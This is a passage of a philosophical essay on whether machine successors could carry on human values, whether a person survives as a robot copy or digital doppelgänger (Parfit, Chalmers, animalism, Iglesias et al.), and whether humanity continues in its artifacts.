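Singer would replace species membership with the characteristics of a person, such as self-awareness and rationality. Williams asks why these should count when being human does not, since we admire them but also care about human beings. Saying that the world is simply better for containing self-aware creatures brings back the cosmic ranking. Singer's own answer is that suffering is what ultimately matters, and that persons can suffer in special ways. Williams replies that taking in all the world's suffering at once, even for a moment, would be unendurable, and that anyone who acted on it would want to annihilate the planet.

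His question is just as hard for the transmission view. Moravec and Minsky prize mind and culture, and see the body mainly as a carrier for them. But if the universe has no preferences, prizing minds above bodies is also just a preference that some people have. It would be unfair to dismiss an attachment to human beings for having no deeper justification when a love of knowledge has none either.

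Williams ends with a story about aliens who are kind, reasonable and moderately good-looking, and who have been much more successful than we have at running peaceful societies. They offer to rid us painlessly of our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. Some humans want to collaborate, and others organise resistance under the slogan "Defend humanity". Williams says the resisters are appealing to loyalty to one's species, an ethical idea that we already have but seldom need to spell out because no other animal could share it. He then supposes that the aliens decide this part of the universe will never improve until we are gone. The collaborators might agree, and any who were reluctant could not be sure that their reluctance wasn't another prejudice. Williams thinks the only question left would be which side you are on.

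Shiller's proposal is close to this last case, with machines in place of aliens. *In Defense of the 'Human Prejudice'* (Patrone 2013) also brings Williams into the dispute with transhumanists, who favour enhancing human beings and tend to think that species membership is morally irrelevant.

Williams does not say which loyalties are acceptable. A set of teaching notes, *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, asks about loyalty to one's race, sex or nation, and doubts that partiality is ever acceptable without a justification. *A Sensible Speciesism?* defends Williams against related objections from the philosopher Julian Savulescu. Savulescu thinks that Williams underestimates how similar favouring one's own species is to racism, and ignores how arbitrary species membership is. He also thinks that Williams relies on internalism, a disputed theory on which a person has a reason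 to do something only if it connects with what she already cares about.

Williams's reply to the comparison with racism works better for animals than for machines. He argues partly that animals cannot ask for a justification or understand one, so the only question for us is how to treat them. He admits that this would change if creatures arrived who could argue with us. Successors that carried on human knowledge and values presumably could. They could ask why not being human should count against them, and "because we are human" would be a poor answer to successors who had read all of our philosophy.

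Loyalty also needs somebody to be loyal to. Williams's story has living people to defend. In a slow climate disaster, the machines threaten nobody, and after the last death no humans are left to side with. Loyalty to the species is a strong reason to spend money on prevention and to refuse Shiller's proposal, but a weak one to prefer an empty planet to one where machines remember human beings and look after their graves.

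### Values that need a body

A third defence of the body starts from the transmission view's own aim of passing on human values. Given that aim, it matters what those values require of whoever holds them. Williams says that human values are "values that express our humanity", not merely values that humans happen to have.

Agar (2010), in *Humanity's End*, argues that which experiences are valuable depends partly on one's species, and that this gives us a strong reason to remain human. The philosopher Nicholas Agar is writing about radical enhancement, in which people would change themselves far beyond normal human limits. His thought is that members of one species can rightly value an experience that would have no value for members of another. Applied to machine successors, the argument would go roughly as follows:

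1. Much of what people value concerns things that happen to bodies like ours, such as hunger, touch, birth and death.
2. On Scheffler's account, valuing something involves being open to emotions about it and treating facts about it as reasons for acting.
3. A machine without such a body would have little occasion for many of these emotions and reasons.
4. So if people passed these values to such a machine, the values would change, or the machine would hold little more than a record of them.

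People value meals partly because they get hungry, and because a host who gives her guests the best piece goes without it herself. A machine that runs on sunlight could store every recipe and even cook, but it wouldn't get hungry or go without food to feed a guest. Similarly, someone who holds a dying friend's hand is doing something she couldn't do by sending a message.

Whether machines that build other machines have something like parenthood depends on how the new machines start out. Human parents look after a child who is born helpless and takes many years to grow up. A machine that builds another machine already equipped with language and a working knowledge of physics has done something more like publishing a book. But if the builders chose to make machines that started out ignorant and needed care, some of what people value in raising children might return.

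Courage seems to require mortality. Aristotle thought it absurd to call the gods brave, because they have nothing to fear. The uploaded minds in Finneron-Burns's example would feel no physical pain, and a machine that had saved a copy of itself before walking into a fire would risk only the memories it had formed since. But not every machine would be so safe. Lavazza and Vilaça treat it as a sacrifice when Klara gives up her component for Josie. A machine that could lose something irreplaceable would have a chance to be brave, whatever it was made of.

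This argument answers Sauchelli better than kinship does. If it works, the body needs no separate defense alongside reason, culture and flourishing, because much of our culture and flourishing would be impossible without it. But the argument gives a reason to preserve only a kind of body, and in the case of courage perhaps only a kind of vulnerability. It gives no reason to preserve *Homo sapiens* in particular, since a species descended from ours that ate, raised children and died would hold these values as well as we do. It also gives no reason to preserve our outward shape, since an object can have that shape without bodily needs such as hunger.

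There are two objections to Agar's argument. First, being human does not by itself give anyone a reason to stay human, any more than being a smoker gives someone a reason to keep smoking. Second, if what is good depends on the kind of creature, a planet of machines might be full of things that are good for machines. Lavazza and Vilaça cite Murphy, who remarks that what is good for human beings may differ in kind from what is good for bacteria. Agar's argument therefore leaves open whether a world of successors would be valuable, but it does make it doubtful that the values in that world would be ours.

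A reviewer asked Lavazza and Vilaça whether artificial heirs might have different concepts from their makers, and whether their existence would be desirable only for us or for them too. They replied that perpetuating value on Earth can be considered objectively good for every entity we can conceive of, and that successors would be in much the same position as humans, who also did not choose their world. The comparison is reasonable, but it concerns whether the heirs would have grounds for complaint, and heirs who were quite content could still see no point in human customs such as a birthday dinner.

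### Whether a human shape does any work

Case B tests whether outward shape matters by itself, because its gravel-sorters resemble humans only in shape. It is hard to see what the world would lose if plain boxes on wheels sorted the gravel instead. The last people might like the thought of figures like themselves walking about on Earth, but that is a reason to want a memorial, which a statue could provide.

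How someone looks can matter a great deal to those who have to look at them. Williams imagines other aliens who are benevolent but unforgettably disgusting. Their faces seethe with what seem to be worms, and they want to live very closely with us. He doubts that we could deal with this by telling ourselves that disgust is not a moral reason. But this problem comes from living together. It might be a reason to give a pleasant face to the robots that nursed the last human beings, though after those people had died, no human being would be left to mind how the robots looked.

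Lavazza and Vilaça nevertheless choose humanoid robots. They take the idea from Ishiguro's novel, where the likeness has a purpose because Josie's parents would be living with the copy, and apply it to a planet without "any human observer". They say that the whole human heritage would remain inscribed in each android, and add that Klara is indistinguishable from Josie even to Josie's parents. But Klara never takes Josie's place, and even if she had fooled the parents, that would show only that a robot had copied one girl well, not that it had inherited the human heritage.

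When Lavazza and Vilaça explain why successors would be worth having, they mention consciousness, rationality and moral behaviour, none of which requires a human form. They do want the successors to have bodies, partly because they want something like a population and suspect that, if consciousness arose in supercomputers, there might be too few of these to form one. They also doubt that an AI could keep itself supplied with energy without high-performance robots to work for it. These are reasons for having many capable bodies, but not for making them human in form. One of their examples, the robot painter Ai-Da, has human features, but it draws using a camera in its eye and a robotic hand, and looking human doesn't help it do so.

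In their reply to Erler, Lavazza and Vilaça consider a different design for successors, a hybrid of digital devices and brain organoids, which are small models of the brain grown in a laboratory. They hope such research will help explain consciousness and bring them closer to successors with some value. The design changes the successors' material and perhaps their functional organisation, but it does not involve making them look human. Erler's assessment in *AI Successors Worth Creating* is not based on shape either.

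The best argument for a human shape is that people have built so much around it. Violins suit human hands, and dances are made for bodies with knees. A machine with fingers could find out why a passage in a sonata is difficult by playing it, rather than only reading that it is. So a human shape may help successors take up certain human activities, but only if they want to. The robots in Case B have hands but no interest in music, so their hands do not make them better heirs.

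### What each side can concede

Defenders of the transmission view can reply that people are attached to the human form only because it is familiar, since they have never lived with any other kind of person. A child who grew up with machine teachers and friends might feel just as much at home with them.

This is probably true, but it doesn't show that the attachment is a mistake. A man's love for his mother also owes a lot to years of living with her, and nobody tells him to discount it for that reason. The reply does show that kinship could extend to new companions. Finneron-Burns uses kinship to exclude machines, but if the last generation had come to love its machines, kinship would be a reason to include them.

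They can also point out that people often hold values they do not live out in their own bodies. A celibate priest can value parenthood, worry about the families in his parish, and give up his evenings to help them. A man who has lost his sense of taste can care very much whether his guests enjoy their dinner. If machines could have the emotions that valuing requires, they might value these things in the same way.

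But the priest's parishioners have children and the guests eat, whereas nobody would do either on a planet with only machines. Machines that valued parenthood as the priest does would want there to be parents. Lavazza and Vilaça suggest that successors might restart life from chemical components if it had been destroyed, and might speed up evolution towards beings like us. They offer this as one source of the machines' worth. Machines that had really inherited values that depend on bodies would also make restoring such life one of their first projects, if the climate ever allowed it. They would then be looking after the Earth until somebody could live there again, rather than permanently replacing humanity.

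Defenders of the transmission view need to separate values that depend heavily on the body from those that don't. Honesty, fairness and a love of mathematics depend little on the body, and there is no obvious reason a machine couldn't carry them on. In a machine, the pleasure of eating and the comfort of being held would change or survive only as records. Defenders can accept this, and can even agree that biological descendants would make better heirs than machines because they could carry on more values. But they cannot accept that being human matters in itself, whatever values a successor holds.

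People who care about human bodies can accept that the machines in Case C would be better than a bare archive, or than nothing. MacLean suggests that we might be "somewhat consoled" if invading aliens were about to end humanity but guaranteed that its best accomplishments would survive. Finneron-Burns's conclusion, as she states it, is hard to reconcile with this consolation. But she could give up the claim that a world of machines is no better than extinction and keep the rest of her view. She would still say that humanity had ended, but she could be glad that something good had followed it.

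After these concessions, some people would still grieve that nobody in the new world was human, even if the machines had taken on every value a machine can hold. Williams would not consider this grief irrational, but Sauchelli would ask what anyone should do differently because of it. While people can still prevent extinction, they should try harder to do so. Once they can't, the grief may give them no reason to choose one kind of machine over another, or to avoid building machines.

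## Whether an artifact with a person's values is that person

Some people who would welcome machines as heirs to human values also hope to survive as machines themselves. Anna, for example, is a retired teacher in the last human generation who loves chamber music and won't lie even when a lie would save her trouble. As in Case D, her neighbours build a robot with her memories, character and values, and it carries on after she dies. Anna wants to know whether she will survive as that robot.

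There is a simple reason to think Anna won't survive as a robot that shares her values. The robot is similar to her in that respect, but being similar to someone isn't the same as being that person.

Having a person's values is not enough to be that person. Suppose Anna's friend Beth comes to share all of Anna's values. If that were enough to make her Anna, the two friends would be the same person, even though they are clearly two people. Anna's husband would also have no reason to mourn when Anna died, because his wife would still be alive as Beth.

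The robot has more in common with Anna than Beth does, because it has Anna's memories and character as well as her values. So someone who thinks Anna survives as the robot could say that survival requires all three.

### One Anna and two robots

Suppose the builders load the whole package into two robots, R1 and R2, and send R1 to Norway and R2 to Chile. The duplication argument then goes like this:

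1. Suppose that anything with Anna's memories, character and values is Anna.
2. Then R1 = Anna and R2 = Anna.
3. If two things are each identical to a third, they are identical to each other, so R1 = R2.
4. But R1 is in Norway and R2 is not, so by Leibniz's Law R1 ≠ R2.
5. So the supposition is false.

The argument doesn't rule out that one of the robots is Anna for some other reason. But if the builders made both from the same files on the same afternoon, it is hard to see what would make R1 Anna rather than the other robot. The argument also doesn't settle what happens if they build only one. Someone could say that a single robot would be Anna, but that if a second were built, it would not be. Yet it is odd for Anna's survival to depend on a machine in another country.

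The problem also arises without robots. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* entry describes a case from a 1950s article by Bernard Williams, in which a man called Charlie loses his memories and acquires accurate memories of Guy Fawkes's life. This isn't enough to make Charlie the same person as Fawkes, because the same thing could happen to Charlie's brother on the same night, and Fawkes can't have come back as two men.

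Asking the robots whether they are Anna won't settle the question, because R1 and R2 may both be sincere when they say yes. The same entry describes a machine that scans a person in one box and assembles a perfect duplicate in another. Both wake up with the same apparent memories and the same reasons for thinking they are the original, but only one of them is right.

On David Lewis's view, both copies can count as survivors in cases like these. He held that there were two people all along, who shared a body and all their thoughts until the copying separated them, as two roads can share a stretch before they fork. This view is consistent, but it implies that the number of people who shared Anna's body while she was alive depends on how many robots somebody builds after her death.

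### What the main theories say about Case D

Most philosophers who have written on personal identity since the early twentieth century hold some version of the psychological-continuity view. Derek Parfit (1973) defines the terms he used in developing his own version. A direct psychological relation holds between an experience and the later memory of it, between an intention and the action that carries it out, or between different expressions of one lasting character trait. Connectedness means that such direct relations hold over time, and continuity means that a chain of them holds.

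The chain of memories is needed because people forget. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a student pays a fine for overdue library books. As a middle-aged lawyer she remembers paying it, but in old age she remembers only her legal career. If direct memory determined identity, the old woman would be the lawyer and the lawyer would be the student, but the old woman would not be the student, which is impossible. A chain solves this problem because it connects the old woman to the student through the lawyer.

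Chains can fork, however, so these philosophers usually add that a later being is Anna only if nobody else at that time is also continuous with her. A single robot could then be Anna if it got her psychology in the right way, but if there were two such robots, neither would be Anna. So a technician who ran the copying program twice by mistake would prevent R1 from being Anna without ever touching R1.

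The inventor Ray Kurzweil holds a computational version of this view. He compares himself to the pattern water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream. The pattern can last for years while the water changes every millisecond. On his version, the essential thing about Anna is how her brain processes information, so she could move to a computer if that pattern were moved there. Kurzweil himself asks what would follow if someone copied the pattern.

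The philosopher Susan Schneider discusses that question in Nautilus' *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?*, using Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*. Jake Sullivan has an inoperable brain tumour and pays a company to transfer his mind into an android. After the scan, he is still in the tube with the tumour, and he must live out his days in a colony on the moon while the android takes over his possessions. Both have Jake's pattern, so the pattern view implies that both are Jake, but they can't both be. Schneider suggests adding that a person must follow an unbroken path through space and time. Only the man who flies to the moon meets this condition, so, as she points out, uploading is no longer a way to survive.

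Jake's story shows that having the pattern is not enough to be Jake, but it doesn't show that an unbroken path is also required. A rule against forking would also stop the android from being Jake, though it would imply, less plausibly, that the man who flies to the moon isn't Jake either, since both he and the android are continuous with Jake. Anna's robot has no unbroken path back to her, so requiring one would stop it from being Anna, but a rule against forking would not, because she has died by the time the robot is at work.

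Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, imagines that a company uploads Dave without harming him, leaving two conscious beings, BioDave and DigiDave. It is natural to think that BioDave is Dave, with Dave's house and friends, and that DigiDave is a copy. But if DigiDave is not Dave while the original brain exists, it is unclear why destroying that brain would turn him into Dave.

On Robert Nozick's closest-continuer theory, a person survives as whichever later thing is most closely related to them, provided it is close enough. BioDave is closer to Dave than DigiDave is, but if BioDave is gone, DigiDave may be the closest. Anna's robot could qualify in the same way after her death, but if there were two equally good robots, neither would be closest. The problem, as Chalmers notes, is that this makes survival depend on outside facts. Suppose the robot starts work on Monday while Anna is in a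 coma, and she dies on Wednesday. The theory seems to imply that the robot became Anna on Wednesday, although nothing about it changed.

Animalism gives the clearest answer. It holds that Anna is an organism, and the robot isn't one, so the robot isn't Anna. Eric Olson, one of animalism's main defenders, allows that intelligent robots could be people, but holds that none of them could be a person who was once a human being. Animalism fits how people talk about ultrasound pictures. Parents think they are seeing someone who will later learn to speak, although no adult is psychologically continuous with a twelve-week-old foetus. Animalism also avoids a problem for psychological views. A healthy human organism seems able to think, so if Anna is something other than her organism, there are two thinkers wherever she is.

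The usual objection to animalism concerns brain transplants. If surgeons put Anna's brain into another body, most people feel that she would go with it, but animalism implies that she would stay behind without a brain. This objection is serious, but it gives little support to the claim that the robot is Anna. The transplant case is convincing because the organ Anna thinks with has moved, and in Case D that organ has died with her.

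| Theory | One robot with Anna's memories and character | Two such robots |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological continuity without forking | Anna, if the cause is of the right kind | Neither is Anna |
| Pattern view | Anna, if it has her whole pattern | Both are Anna, which is impossible |
| Pattern view with an unbroken path | Not Anna | Neither is Anna |
| Animalism | Not Anna | Neither is Anna |
| Closest continuer | Anna, if it is close enough | Neither is Anna, if they tie |

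Philosophers disagree about what makes someone the same person over time. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers in which 34 per cent accepted or leaned towards a psychological view and 17 per cent a biological one. Asked about a teleporter that rebuilds a traveller from new matter, 38 per cent leaned towards saying the traveller survives and 31 per cent towards saying the traveller dies.

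### The right kind of cause

A robot that had Anna's memories by accident would not count as Anna under any of the psychological theories. A later being is psychologically connected with her only if its mental states are as they are largely because hers were as they were. If a faulty factory in another century built a machine that happened to "remember" her wedding, the match would be a coincidence, so the machine would not be psychologically connected with her.

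Philosophers disagree about which causes count. Suppose a machine copies the contents of Anna's brain into another brain and wipes the original. Sydney Shoemaker thinks she could move from one body to another in this way, but Peter Unger disagrees. Steuwer (2020), in *Why It Does Not Matter What Matters*, reports that Parfit accepts any cause when the question is what matters in survival. For identity, Olson (2015) quotes a stricter criterion of Parfit's, on which the continuity must have "its normal cause, enough of the same brain". Anna's robot has none of her brain, so it does not meet the stricter criterion.

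Chalmers thinks gradual replacement is the safest method of uploading. Suppose that every month engineers replace one per cent of Dave's brain with circuits that do the same work. After a hundred months he has no biological brain left, but no single month's work seems likely to kill him. If he survives every step, he survives the whole process. Someone who doubts that a sudden copy would be Dave can still accept this if they think the intermediate stages preserve his identity. Anna's robot did not go through such stages, because it never shared a working brain with her.

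In Lavazza and Vilaça's plan the causal link is more distant, because their robots would learn about a person's life from observation and stored recordings. Chalmers discusses a much more ambitious version, in which a superintelligent AI rebuilds someone from brain scans, genetic material, videos, writings and the testimony of people who knew them. If it rebuilt Einstein, an optimist would say that Einstein had woken from a long coma, and a pessimist would say that at best a copy of him had survived. But Chalmers assumes that the result works almost exactly as the original brain did, and a robot that had only studied Anna's behaviour and her stories would fall far short of that.

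Memories would be preserved least well. Suppose Anna has completely forgotten a day in Bergen and then reads about it in her old diary. She learns that she went to the fish market in the rain, but she still doesn't remember it. A robot trained on her diaries would know about her whole life in this way, without remembering any of it. Where the records had gaps, the builders would have to guess, perhaps from what was typical of women her age. Even if they guessed correctly, that part of the robot would not come from Anna.

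Values survive the process better, because people normally pick up values through observation and stories. Anna's honesty could have shaped the robot's much as her grandmother's shaped hers. But Anna is not her grandmother, and the teacher whose pupils kept up her standards still died. So values are passed on in the most ordinary way, but everyone already agrees that this doesn't preserve the person.

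### Copies of copies

Robots wear out too. Suppose that Anna's robot eventually builds a replacement for itself, which builds another, and that every version, including the first robot, keeps 95 per cent of the traits of whoever came before it. Suppose also that the losses are independent, so that a trait of Anna's is as likely to drop out at each step as any other. On average, the share of Anna's traits left in version *n* is then

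0.95 × 0.95 × … × 0.95 (*n* times) = 0.95ⁿ

| Version | Share of Anna's traits |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 77% |
| 10 | 60% |
| 13 | 51% |
| 14 | 49% |
| 50 | 8% |
| 100 | 0.6% |

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) defines strong connectedness as at least half the number of direct connections that hold, over every day, in the lives of nearly all actual people. Nearly all of a person's traits last from one day to the next, so if each trait counts as one connection, the threshold is roughly half of Anna's traits. Version 13 is just above this threshold and version 14 is just below it.

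However, each version keeps 95 per cent of the previous version's traits, far above the threshold, so the chain never breaks, and both the fourteenth and the hundredth versions are psychologically continuous with Anna. If an unforked chain with any sort of cause were enough for identity, the hundredth version would be Anna, although it would have fewer than one in a hundred of her traits.

Human lives are a little like this, even if it sounds absurd. A woman of ninety may have kept very little of what she was like at five, but nobody doubts that she was that child. Karpus and Strasser (2025), in *Persons and their Digital Replicas*, think that someone who says "I am now a different person from the one I was ten years ago" may be stating a fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes such remarks to be about what sort of person someone is, since a person must exist at both times to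 have changed. People also don't regret every lost connection to their earlier selves. Someone who has spent years trying to get rid of her bad temper won't mourn it when it goes.

Builders would most want to break the assumption of independence. Suppose Anna's values make up a fifth of her traits and the builders keep those fixed, while everything else fades at the same rate as before. The fourteenth version would then keep 59 per cent of her traits, and the hundredth just over 20 per cent, almost all of it values. The builders would have passed on her values, but the hundredth version would be far below Parfit's threshold.

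### Parfit's reply

Parfit accepts that a replica may not be the original person, but he thinks this matters much less than people suppose. He argues for this by imagining a person whose brain is divided. Some people live with only one hemisphere, since surgeons occasionally remove the other to treat severe epilepsy. If surgeons destroyed one of Anna's hemispheres and transplanted the other into an empty head, she would survive on a psychological view. If they instead transplanted both, each into a different head, two people would wake up, and Anna couldn't be both of them. If forking rules out identity, she would be neither, so she would have ceased to exist.

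Yet nothing has gone wrong from Anna's point of view. Each of the two people is related to her exactly as the single survivor would have been, and the only difference is that the other also exists. It would be strange for her to beg the surgeons to destroy a healthy hemisphere so that she could stay alive. Parfit concludes that she had reason to want somebody in the future to have the right psychological relation to her, rather than to be identical to her. He calls this relation, which consists of connectedness, continuity or both, Relation R. By the same reasoning, he says that being destroyed and replicated by a teleporter would be "about as good as ordinary survival". According to Karpus and Strasser, he later dropped the word "about".

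An animalist can reject the first step by denying that Anna goes with the transplanted hemisphere. Lewis instead holds that both of the people who wake up existed all along, and that identity can still matter. The philosopher Richard Swinburne objected that if personal identity consists only of these continuities, we ought not to care whether we live or die, because mere continuity has no value. Parfit (1982) replies that everyone must give the continuities some weight, because if we kept our identity but lost every connection of memory and intention, we could not act, plan or even think.

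This is a good answer to Swinburne. A future in which Anna exists in some bare sense, with no trace of her memories or purposes, would not be worth much to her. But this shows only that the continuities are a large part of what she wants. The argument that they are all of it depends mostly on the case of division.

If Parfit is right, the duplication argument is much less important. It still proves that R1 and R2 can't both be Anna, but she could regard both roughly as she regards her own future, provided they are R-related to her.

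### Whether shared values are enough for what matters

Values are only one part of Relation R, which also includes memories, intentions, beliefs and character traits. If values make up a fifth of Anna's psychology, as in the example above, a machine that shared only her values would have at most a fifth of the full connection with her. Beth shares all of Anna's values but might not be connected with her at all. If Beth reached those values on her own, their agreement is a coincidence, and even a theory that accepts any kind of cause requires a causal link between the two.

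Suppose instead that Beth got her values from Anna. Karpus and Strasser think that a "sliver" of Anna can then extend to Beth, provided that Beth sincerely adopts the values and that they come from Anna, directly or through something like a book. If Beth forms her views in reaction against Anna's, Anna has only influenced her. They also say that a sliver is not enough for a person to continue, and that readers who absorb Parfit's outlook from his books don't become Parfit.

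Parfit found some comfort in connections like these, writing that after his death there would be memories of his life, thoughts influenced by his own, and things done on his advice. He compared his earlier view of himself to living in a glass tunnel, and said that when he changed his mind the walls disappeared and other people seemed closer. That is a reason to be less troubled by death, but it does not show that he would survive.

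So the machines of Case C, which hold the values of humanity in general, offer Anna very little of what Parfit thinks matters. They may owe something to her, as they do to millions of others, and whether humanity continues in them is a separate issue. The robot in Case D offers far more, if its causes count and if it has a mind at all. Karpus and Strasser leave open whether psychological connections need conscious experience. If they do, an unconscious replica is no part of Anna, though it could still pass slivers of her to conscious beings, as a book can. (Even if they don't, there is Erler's doubt about whether surviving without consciousness would be worth having.)

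### Digital doppelgängers

People have already built simple versions of Anna's robot. Kelley and Blumenthal-Barby (2025), in *Digital Doppelgängers, Grief Bots, and Transformational Challenges*, describe Sun Kai, who talks every day to an AI avatar of his dead mother. Karpus and Strasser recount how researchers trained a language model on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Experts found it hard to tell the model's answers from his, and people who were not philosophers did no better than chance. After Dennett died, the researchers deleted the model, as they had agreed with him. This agreement suggests that neither he nor the researchers thought he might survive in the model.

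In *Digital Doppelgängers and Lifespan Extension* (*American Journal of Bioethics*, 2024), Iglesias, Earp and colleagues ask what a digital doppelgänger, an AI program that mimics one person's character, style, memories and judgements as closely as possible, could do for the person it imitates. They claim that it could achieve, as a second-best, some of the aims for which people want longer lives, but not that anyone literally survives as one.

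Iglesias and colleagues list three things people want: to go on having experiences, to leave a mark on the world, and to look after the people they love. They assume that current and near-future language models have no experiences, so they give up on the first aim and argue for the other two.

Iglesias and colleagues' main example is a novelist with Alzheimer's disease who has written 80 per cent of her last book. She trains a model on everything she has written, gives it a detailed outline of the ending, and asks her spouse to run it after her death. The model writes the rest in her voice, and she would have approved of it. Iglesias and colleagues grant that the model intended nothing, but they still think it right to say that she finished the novel through it, because her skill and plans did so much to shape the ending.

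A doppelgänger can fulfill some of a person's wishes because some wishes can come true without the person experiencing it. A woman who wants her cathedral built gets what she wants if the builders finish it after her death, and a doppelgänger could help them do so. But someone who wants to live to see Halley's Comet does not get what he wants if he is in a coma when it passes, even if a doppelgänger sees it.

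Iglesias and colleagues borrow two cases from the philosopher Jeff McMahan to assess how much a person should care, for her own sake, about a doppelgänger. In one, a soldier must go on a fatal mission but may first have a perfect replica made and send it instead. McMahan suggests that most people would send the replica, which implies that they don't consider it as good as themselves. In the other, a missile is about to hit the Pentagon, and an employee there has just enough time to transmit the data for a replica to Alaska. Most people think it better to leave a replica than to leave nothing.

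Iglesias and colleagues tentatively conclude from this that a person has most reason to care about a future being who has her own working brain, then about a conscious replica, and then about a doppelgänger that only behaves as she would. The order can change because these relations come in degrees. The novelist might sensibly spend her last clear months training the model if it is more likely than she is to finish the book well. They admit that they are not certain, and that some readers will see no self-interested reason to care about a doppelgänger.

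The example of the novel is persuasive, but it is far from a case of survival. A friend with a good ear and the same outline could have finished the book, and nobody would think that the novelist lived on as her friend. The example shows that some of the things people want from a longer life don't require them to be alive, which is why they write wills.

Several of the peer commentaries published with the article question even the modest claim. Lazaridis (2025) takes the position in his title, *Digital Doppelgängers: They Will Matter When Conscious*. *Who Achieves What?* (2025) is about the subjective side of the supposedly objective goods. The model can give the novelist what she wanted if that was a finished book, but perhaps not if she wanted to finish it herself. *The Authenticity Requirement* (2025) argues that using digital twins for such ends can be self-defeating. Readers who bought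 the novel to hear from her one last time might well feel cheated by the final chapters.

Other commentaries are about making and controlling the programs. Häyry and Sukenick (2025), in *Digital Doppelgängers Cannot Be Ethically Created*, reject making them at all, and Zohny (2025), in *The Specter of Corporate Necromancy*, asks who would control the programs that stand in for the dead. D'Alessandro, Ford and Yankoski, in *I Contain Multitudes*, are more sympathetic but think one program can't serve every purpose. They distinguish a family heirloom, a research archive, a public legacy and a surrogate that carries on the person's projects, and would train and govern each differently. One person might then have several doppelgängers running at once, which would defeat the project if each of them had to be her, but not if they only work on her behalf.

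Four of the original team have since examined how a relationship with a doppelgänger might change its user's own values and concerns, in *Digital Doppelgängers, Human Relationships, and Practical Identity* (Voinea, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025).

In Anna's world there would be no such users, with no husband to run the program after her death and no children to comfort. The aim of looking after loved ones would no longer apply, unless she had come to love some of the machines. Her projects could still continue. A robot could finish any novel she had been writing, though most novelists also hope for readers.

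## Whether humanity continues in the artifacts it leaves behind

Nobody who was alive in 1850 is alive today, but humanity did not end when the last of them died. So a robot can help carry humanity on, as a new baby does, without being Anna or anyone else who lived before it. Conversely, if Anna survived as a robot while everyone else died, humanity would hardly have continued. A theory of personal identity is therefore not enough to determine whether humanity continues.

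Duplication is also less of a problem for humanity than for Anna, who couldn't be both R1 in Norway and R2 in Chile. Humanity already lives in both countries, and if half of all people moved to Mars, nobody would need to ask which half was the real humanity. If machines can carry humanity on at all, two colonies of them could do it together in the same way. The problem might return if the colonies came to have nothing in common. Biologists face a similar problem when one species splits into two, and some consider the parent species to have ended at the split.

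Humanity can outlast all its present members, but whether it does depends on who or what replaces them. A forest can outlast every tree in it as long as new trees grow. But if a forester replaced each dead tree with a plastic one, the forest would eventually be gone, even if nobody could say exactly when. Anyone who thinks machines could continue humanity has to explain why machines would be more like new trees than plastic ones.

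### Descent, culture, likeness and making

People belong to humanity because their parents did. This thought fits the theory of species that the philosopher of biology David Hull developed in *A Matter of Individuality* (1978). Hull argued that a species is a single historical thing, with a beginning, a location and eventually an end. Organisms are parts of it, roughly as cells are parts of a body. A species is therefore unlike gold, which is a kind: anything with the right atomic structure is gold, wherever it came from. On this view, if animals exactly like an extinct pterodactyl evolved again from different ancestors, they would be a new species.

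If Hull is right and humanity is the species *Homo sapiens*, no machine can belong to humanity, because no machine has human parents. Making machines more like people would not change this, since membership would still depend on descent.

The same reasoning excludes our distant descendants once they have become another species, a conclusion many people would resist. The forum post *Are existential risks just about humanity* considers people who have evolved, or altered themselves, until they could no longer interbreed with today's humans. It argues that this need not be a catastrophe, because there is no reason to think the biological concept of a species matches what we have reason to value. Hull could agree, since his thesis is about what species are and leaves open whether humanity is only a species.

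If humanity included all our descendants, even after our species ended, it might in ten million years consist of burrowing animals without language. Few people would say that humanity was still going. *Why I am not a successionist* accepts extremely gradual improvement if each generation endorses the next and nobody is "replaced" at any particular instant. But even if every generation were happy with its own children, the first could still be horrified by the hundredth.

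People also inherit language, songs and ways of arguing, and machines that learned from human books and teachers would inherit these too. This cultural descent is the most natural reason to count the machines of Case C as part of humanity, since they have no human shape but hold human knowledge and values. However, people can inherit a culture without joining the group it came from. Lavazza and Vilaça suggest that human knowledge and skills could be a gift to extraterrestrials who reached the Earth after we had gone. Suppose these visitors learned to read our scores and took up chamber music. They would have learned from us just as the machines had, but they would still be aliens. Cultural descent isn't necessary for being human either, since a baby who dies in her first week is human despite having learned almost nothing.

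Humanity might instead be united by a shared nature, such as the capacity for reason, language and emotion. On this view, machines with the right capacities would be part of humanity, but so would beings who had never had anything to do with us. If creatures in another galaxy reasoned, talked and fell in love exactly as people do, and an asteroid killed everyone on Earth, humanity would not continue in that galaxy.

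Unlike such creatures, artifacts are connected to us because people made them. In *Posthuman Life* (2014), the philosopher David Roden distinguishes the biological species, or "narrow humanity", from "wide humanity", the network of people and the things they have built and tamed, including tools, cities and farm animals. A thing descends technologically from this network when some part of the network makes it, and machines that build other machines pass the descent on. Like Hull, Roden traces a history, so he does not need a list of features that all humans share.

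All the machines in Cases B, C and D descend from us in this way, but for Roden, descent alone does not make something part of humanity. He calls something posthuman when it descends from wide humanity but has stopped belonging to it, because it can operate outside the network. Cities and aircraft carriers can't do that yet, because they would soon stop working without people. Machines that went on repairing one another after the last human death would have shown that they could manage without us. In Roden's terms they would probably be posthuman, which means that humanity would have descendants but would not itself still exist. This kind of descent is also very easy to have, since the gravel-sorting robots of Case B have it just as fully as machines that read Homer.

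Each of these criteria gives the wrong answer in some case when used alone, so it makes sense to combine them.

### Sauchelli's account of "us"

Sauchelli's paper, published in *Philosophy of AI* in November 2025, is partly an attempt to do this. He starts from a difficulty for people who write about existential risk. They want an idea of "us" wide enough to include some of our descendants but narrow enough to exclude a dangerous AI. If it were too wide, an AI that killed everyone could count as one of us, and its survival would mean we had not gone extinct.

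Sauchelli asks his readers to imagine that environmental damage leads our descendants to develop new inheritable traits, and that biologists rightly class them as a new species. They still speak some of our languages, appreciate most of our culture and improve on our technology. He suspects that at least some people in the debate would deny that we had gone extinct. To capture this, he defines a property called H:

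x has H = x is *Homo sapiens*, or x is some other kind of biological organism properly related to *Homo sapiens*

Being "properly related" can include ancestry or being a cultural successor with the ability to appreciate and develop what we have made. H therefore combines biological descent with culture and some shared nature. It excludes the machines in Cases B, C and D because none of them is a biological organism.

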